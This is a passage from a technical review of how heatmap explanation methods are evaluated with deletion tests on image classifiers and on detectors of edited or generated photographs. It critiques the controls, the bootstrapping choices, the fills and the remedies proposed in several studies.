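$$\mathrm{AOPC}(M) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[s(x) - s(x^{(k)})\big]$$

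Here $s$ is the detector's score and $x^{(k)}$ is the photograph after $k$ steps of blurring in the order of map $M$. A high AOPC is good. The map's advantage on that photograph is its AOPC minus the control's. They accept a map only if the 95% confidence interval for its average advantage over the best control is entirely above zero.

They compute the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing a sample from the data with replacement, averaging the advantage, and repeating this 2,000 times. It matters whether they draw photographs or scenes, because their 368 locally edited photographs come from only 217 scenes, one of which appears seven times with different edits. If a map does well on one edit of a kitchen, it will probably do well on another, so the second result adds little evidence. In the extreme case where 100 scenes each give four identical results, treating the 400 photographs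 as independent would make the interval half as wide as it should be.

They therefore draw whole scenes, each with all its edits. This widened the intervals for their localisation scores by 5% to 64%. In one comparison, a map no longer seemed significantly worse than the centre blob.

### Twelve of seventeen maps

The main comparison covers 18 maps on the selected detector, with 200 edited photographs and 60 fully generated ones. One map is random, and Kuturin and colleagues score the other 17 by their advantage over it. The table shows ten of these scores, with 95% intervals in brackets.

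| Map | Edited photographs | Generated photographs |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | 0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) |
| Occlusion | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | 0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 (0.124 to 0.193) | 0.059 (0.026 to 0.089) |
| Pooling decomposition | 0.045 (0.019 to 0.073) | 0.052 (0.024 to 0.085) |
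| LayerCAM | 0.025 (−0.007 to 0.074) | 0.015 (−0.005 to 0.036) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 (−0.027 to 0.036) | −0.016 (−0.038 to 0.007) |
| Centre (control) | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) |
| Edges (control) | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) |

The region ensemble and the pooling decomposition are their own methods. The ensemble mainly measures the effect of removing groups of similar pixels. The decomposition splits the transformer's summary of the image into contributions from the patches.

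Twelve of the 17 maps beat the random one on edited photographs, and eight did on generated ones. Two of the 17 are the centre and edge controls, neither of which beat the random map on edited photographs, so 12 of the 15 methods did. The other three, LayerCAM, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, showed no clear advantage on generated photographs either. The way Kuturin and colleagues adapted these methods to a transformer may be at fault.

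This comparison resampled individual photographs rather than scenes, so its intervals for edited photographs are probably too narrow. This probably doesn't matter much, because all twelve intervals would stay above zero even if they were 64% wider, though only barely for the pooling decomposition.

The choice of control matters more. On edited photographs, the centre blob did slightly better than noise on average, so it is arguably the best control there. Four of the twelve maps beat the blob by less than 0.03, and the blob's interval is wide, so those four might not pass if it were the control.

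RISE has the highest advantage on edited photographs, but only 5 of its 200 maps contain any positive values, so a moderator would usually see nothing on them. The deletion test can still score the others because it uses only the order of the patches. Kuturin and colleagues chose the region ensemble for display, and they offer it as a way of locating edits, not as an explanation. They didn't test whether it helps moderators.

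### The same maps on the earlier detector

For the detector from the first repair, no map beat random on edited photographs. That detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, so the logit the maps were meant to explain hardly varied. On generated photographs, two of 13 maps beat random, which is about what chance would produce given the number of tests.

Kuturin and colleagues conclude that the ranking of heatmap methods depends on the detector, but their results support the slightly weaker claim that the detector determines whether anyone can measure a ranking. Attention rollout's average advantage on edited photographs was larger on the earlier detector (0.24) than on the selected one (0.159), but the interval there ran from −0.04 to 0.56, about eight times as wide as on the selected detector. The earlier detector was tested on half as many photographs, which explains only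 a small part of the extra width. The protocol also normalises the scores by dividing them by the change in the logit between the intact photograph and a fully blurred one. That change can be very small, and dividing by it probably made the results so noisy.

The benchmark of eight networks by Nishankar and colleagues gives better evidence that the ranking of methods can change between models. Grad-CAM did well on most of the networks but badly on the two with linear attention. A method's success on one model is therefore a poor reason to trust it on another.

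### Evidence without an outline

The signs of synthesis in a fully generated photograph can be faint statistical patterns across the whole frame, so a good heatmap may lack the compact highlight that people tend to expect. In line with this, the scores for location and for faithfulness ranked the methods differently, even on edited photographs. The pooling decomposition passed the deletion test but matched the edited regions less well than random noise did. The centre blob matched them almost as well as the best method, because the edits tend to be near the centre, but it failed the deletion test.

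Spread-out evidence can also make the acceptance rule reject a correct map. Suppose a logit of 4 comes from four patches that contribute 1 each. Deleting them in any order leaves 3, 2, 1 and 0, so no map can beat a random one, and a flat map would fail even though it is exactly right. The evidence in generated photographs can't be that even, since eight maps passed on them, but most advantages over a random map were smaller there than on edited photographs.

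The centre blob did worse than the random map on generated photographs, and Kuturin and colleagues take this to mean that the centre matters less than a random region. But the random map marks scattered patches, not a single region, and blurring them creates many more borders between sharp and blurred areas, which could disturb the detector by themselves. A blob at a random position would be a better comparison.

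### What deletion does to a model

In any deletion test, the holes themselves can change the output of a model that never saw them in training. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) ran a deletion test on a map of random noise and concluded that isolated missing pixels lower the score by more than the loss of their information would explain.

Jain and colleagues found that the effect can hide all differences between maps. They deleted the top regions of four maps from photographs and counted how often a ResNet-50 changed its prediction. Three were LIME maps, made for that network, a copy trained with a different random seed, and a transformer. The fourth was random. All four changed the prediction about equally often. On a transformer that left out the deleted patches, its own map changed the prediction most often and the random map rarely changed it.

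Blacked-out patches can mislead transformers too. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example in which a vision transformer correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan, the model switches to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. A deletion test would give a good score to any map that had marked those parts as important.

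The size of the deleted pieces also matters, and its effect depends on the fill. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring over segments of an image. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from the model than using one colour for all of them, and it hid even less as the number of segments increased. With very small segments, this fill only slightly pixelates the image.

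### Breast scans with four kinds of deletion

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the fill matters for a medical classifier. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. The model runs each slice of a scan through a vision transformer, then combines the slices with a second transformer. Its accuracy was only 57%.

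They deleted patches in four ways. "Black" and "white" set them to values far outside the range of the scans. "Minimum" set them to the darkest value in the same scan. Attention masking excluded them from the transformer's computations. The table shows deletion scores, where lower is better. Gradient rollout is attention rollout with class gradients, Grad-SAM weights the attention by class gradients, and HiResCAM is similar to Grad-CAM but doesn't average the gradients.

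| Map | Black | White | Minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best map beats the random one by only 0.009, and their confidence intervals overlap. A random order gives 0.355, close to the one third that a three-class model would average if it ignored the scan. The black patches therefore seem to have ruined the predictions almost immediately, whichever patches were covered first. With attention masking, the best map beats the random one by 0.176.

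The ranking of the four methods in the table changes little with the fill. Gradient rollout and Grad-CAM always take the top two places, Grad-SAM is always third and HiResCAM is always last. The top two swap places, but they never differ by more than 0.010. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the fill, which overstates the effect for these four methods. The distance from random does change a great deal. The wafer study, by contrast, found a real reversal in the ranking when blurring replaced zeros as the fill.

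A deletion test usually tracks one class, so it favours maps made for that class over attention rollout, which doesn't depend on the class. To remove this advantage, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes. With attention masking, this worsened gradient rollout's score from 0.336 to 0.409, close to attention rollout's 0.413. Much of gradient rollout's lead therefore came from being specific to the class.

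Grad-CAM worsened further, to 0.475, which is close to random. Part of this decline may come from the conversion, which also replaced the gradients with their absolute values.

With a model this inaccurate, it also matters whether the test uses the predicted class or the correct one, since they differ on about 43% of the test scans. Explaining the model's mistakes would require using the predicted class.

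### Remedies and what they cost

Leaving patches out is the cleanest solution, but it requires a transformer. For other networks, researchers have tried changing the test, the model or the fill.

The easiest change is to run the test more than once. *MambaLIFT* (2026) specifies in advance that its main fill for deleted pixels is an average colour, runs the test on 1,000 photographs not used to tune the method, and then repeats it with blurring. It also deletes pixels both from the top of the ranking down and from the bottom up. Holes do damage in either order, so comparing the two results removes some of the holes' effect, but not all of it if the top pixels are scattered and the bottom ones form large patches.

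Kuturin and colleagues also write that a map should pass with more than one fill. They used only blurring on the selected detector, so no map has met that standard yet. On the earlier detector, replacing blurring with an average colour changed the advantage of one of their region methods from −0.755 to 2.359. They treat this as a warning about the protocol, but it is weak evidence of a real reversal because both intervals included zero, the method beat random on only 53 of 120 photographs, and the centre blob's score also went from negative to positive.

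Another approach is to retrain the network on images with holes, so that holes are not unfamiliar input when it is tested. ROAR, an older procedure, does this by deleting the parts of the training images that a heatmap marks. But the shape of the holes can reveal the class. If a method always cuts dog-shaped holes out of photographs of dogs, the retrained network can recognise dogs by the holes.

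In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) avoid this by fine-tuning the network once on images with randomly placed holes. During the test, they never delete more of the image than they did during fine-tuning. If the limit is 10% of 196 patches and a map marks 60, they delete 19 of those 60 at random. To check the procedure, they degraded existing heatmap methods in steps by adding noise, so they knew the correct order beforehand. Their test recovered this order better than ROAR and ordinary deletion did. But it examines the fine-tuned network, which may use different evidence from the original.

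Sridhar and colleagues correct the network's logits $z$ with a linear formula, $Wz + b$, without changing the network. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the original prediction for the intact image as often as possible. If black patches lower the "tumour" logit by about 2 in every scan, the formula can add the 2 back. The method doesn't need access to the network's internals, but it can only fix errors that are similar across images. Two masked scans with the same logits still get the same prediction, even if only one shows a tumour.

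The most elaborate remedy is to fill the deleted patches with realistic content. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) use an image generator to repaint the highlighted patches as the second most likely class, then check whether the classifier switches to that class. On a ResNet-50, real methods differed from a random map by an average of 0.49 with this test and 0.26 with ordinary deletion. On a transformer, the test was no better than blurring.

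The ranking also changed. Ordinary deletion ranked SmoothGrad first on convolutional networks, while repainting favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad had benefited from highlighting scattered pixels. However, repainting may have the opposite bias, since a generator can paint a convincing cat into one large hole much more easily than into many small ones. Cohen and colleagues compared the methods only with random maps, and a centred blob would have been a useful second control.

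Kuturin and colleagues couldn't repaint the highlighted patches with a generator, because that would add the traces their detector looks for. For their edited photographs, a better fill would be the same patches from the originals, which are in the data set. Swapping them in would remove the edit and leave a plausible photograph. They mention this approach, but their published deletion results use blurring or an average colour. The pasted patches would also need the same compression history as the rest of the photograph, or the detector might respond to the file format again.
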